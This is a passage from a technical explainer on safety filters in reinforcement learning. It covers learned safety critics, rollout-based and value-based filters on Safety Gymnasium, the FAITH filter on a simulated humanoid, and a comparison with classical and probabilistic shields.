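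Errors in a learned critic invalidate different parts of the theorem depending on whether the values are too high or too low. If values that are 4 m too high let the car accelerate towards the wall, training makes the crash more likely, because accelerating earns more reward than coasting. The car stays safe if the values are 4 m too low and rule out coasting, but training cannot recover the lost return.

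Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars or drive round a circle inside a square wall. They trained a safety critic and a fallback policy for 2 million steps, then used them in two filters. The value-based filter compared the critic's estimate with a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot came safely to a stop.

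Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter had no violations, and the value-based filter had fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO. Both filters matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter earned a clearly higher return than the value-based one.

These results fit the theorem but are weaker evidence for learned values. The filter that had no violations uses a simulator at every step, so its safety does not depend on the critic's values. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. They chose 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task, although both tasks used the same robot and measured its margin in metres. The violation count also excludes violations that occurred while the safety policy was learning.

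### FAITH: a learned filter that also limits harm

A filter for a humanoid has to search through actions with dozens of components, and it needs a sensible response when no action is safe. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a neural network to do the filtering. Their safety critic uses the discounted worst-margin update of Fisac and colleagues, with a backup actor that supplies the safest next action. The filter network then learns to change a proposed action so as to minimise

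(executed action − proposed action)² + λ max{0, δ − Q(s, executed action)}

The first term keeps the change small. The second penalises actions whose safety value is below a buffer δ, with a weight λ that rises during training. A separate task policy learns by PPO from reward alone, with the filter in place.

If no action reaches δ, the second term applies to every action, and a large λ makes the filter choose an action almost as safe as the safest one. An ideal filter's choice has a Q-value at most D²/λ below the highest, where D is the largest distance between two actions. The car's accelerations range from −5 to 2 m/s², so with λ = 100 the shortfall is at most 0.49 m. FAITH therefore reduces the depth of an unavoidable failure without switching to another controller.

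The penalty also makes FAITH depend on the scale of the values. When the car is 22 m from the wall, with δ = 0, λ = 1 and a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², an ideal filter reduces the acceleration to 0.78 m/s², which is just safe. If the critic halves every value, the filter reduces the acceleration only to 1.31 m/s², and the car ends up 1.4 m inside the wall. Halving the values would not affect a test of their sign. Doubling λ restores the correct action, so a large λ protects against values that are too small.

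Zhang and colleagues tested this weight on a double integrator whose reward encouraged it to leave the safe region. With the full λ, no run from a feasible start failed, and the return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of an exact controller. Halving λ kept 99.99% of runs safe, but dividing it by four kept only 0.01% safe. Dividing all the critic's values by four would weaken the penalty by the same factor.

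Other tests removed parts of the method. On the Safety Gymnasium circle task, the complete system had no failures and a return of 19.2. When the filter was added only after the task policy had been trained, the return fell to 9.0. This supports training with a filter, even an imperfect one. When the backup actor no longer collected training data, the share of safe runs fell to 97.7% on the circle task and 83.9% on the double integrator.

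The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of areas where people might stand. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a barrier filter that treats the robot as a moving disc. A higher value of the barrier's setting α lets the robot approach faster. Each result covers 4,096 runs.

| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed |
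|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In walking, FAITH achieved almost the same return as the barrier with α = 1 but had about 2 unsafe runs instead of 12. When the robot was pushed, FAITH's lead over the most cautious barrier was less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. In pushed runs where every method failed, FAITH's average deepest intrusion was 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barriers and 0.253 without a filter.

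The return was lower after a push because the task did not count falling as unsafe, so the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. A real G1 did the same under a strong push and stayed upright under a light one, but Zhang and colleagues report no failure rates for the hardware. They also say that FAITH has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite λ and learning errors.

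### Shields and learned safety values compared

| | Classical shield | Probabilistic shield | Failure-probability critic | Learned safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | Everything the system might do | Probabilities of what it might do | None, but examples of failure | None, but examples of failure and a margin |
| Size of system | Few safety-relevant states, such as the tank's 602 | About a million states per calculation in Pac-Man | Camera images and robot hands | Humanoids with 29 joints |
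| Guarantee | No violations, if the model covers reality | Limited risk, if the model and later choices are right | Only if the critic is accurate | Only if the signs are correct |
| Effect of halving all values | None, because actions are only allowed or blocked | None for a ratio test; too lax for an absolute limit on risk | Too lax | None for a sign test; too strict with a buffer |

A classical shield is the better choice when the rules are clear and only a few quantities matter for safety. It can also enforce rules about time, such as the valve's three-second minimum, which a margin can express only if the state includes a timer. Learned values suit systems that are too complicated for a table but have a measurable distance to failure.

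One robot can use both kinds of filter. An engineer could write a shield to enforce a warehouse speed limit and train a safety critic to keep the robot on its feet. Each filter would then have to check the other's corrections, because slowing down suddenly to obey the limit might make the robot fall.
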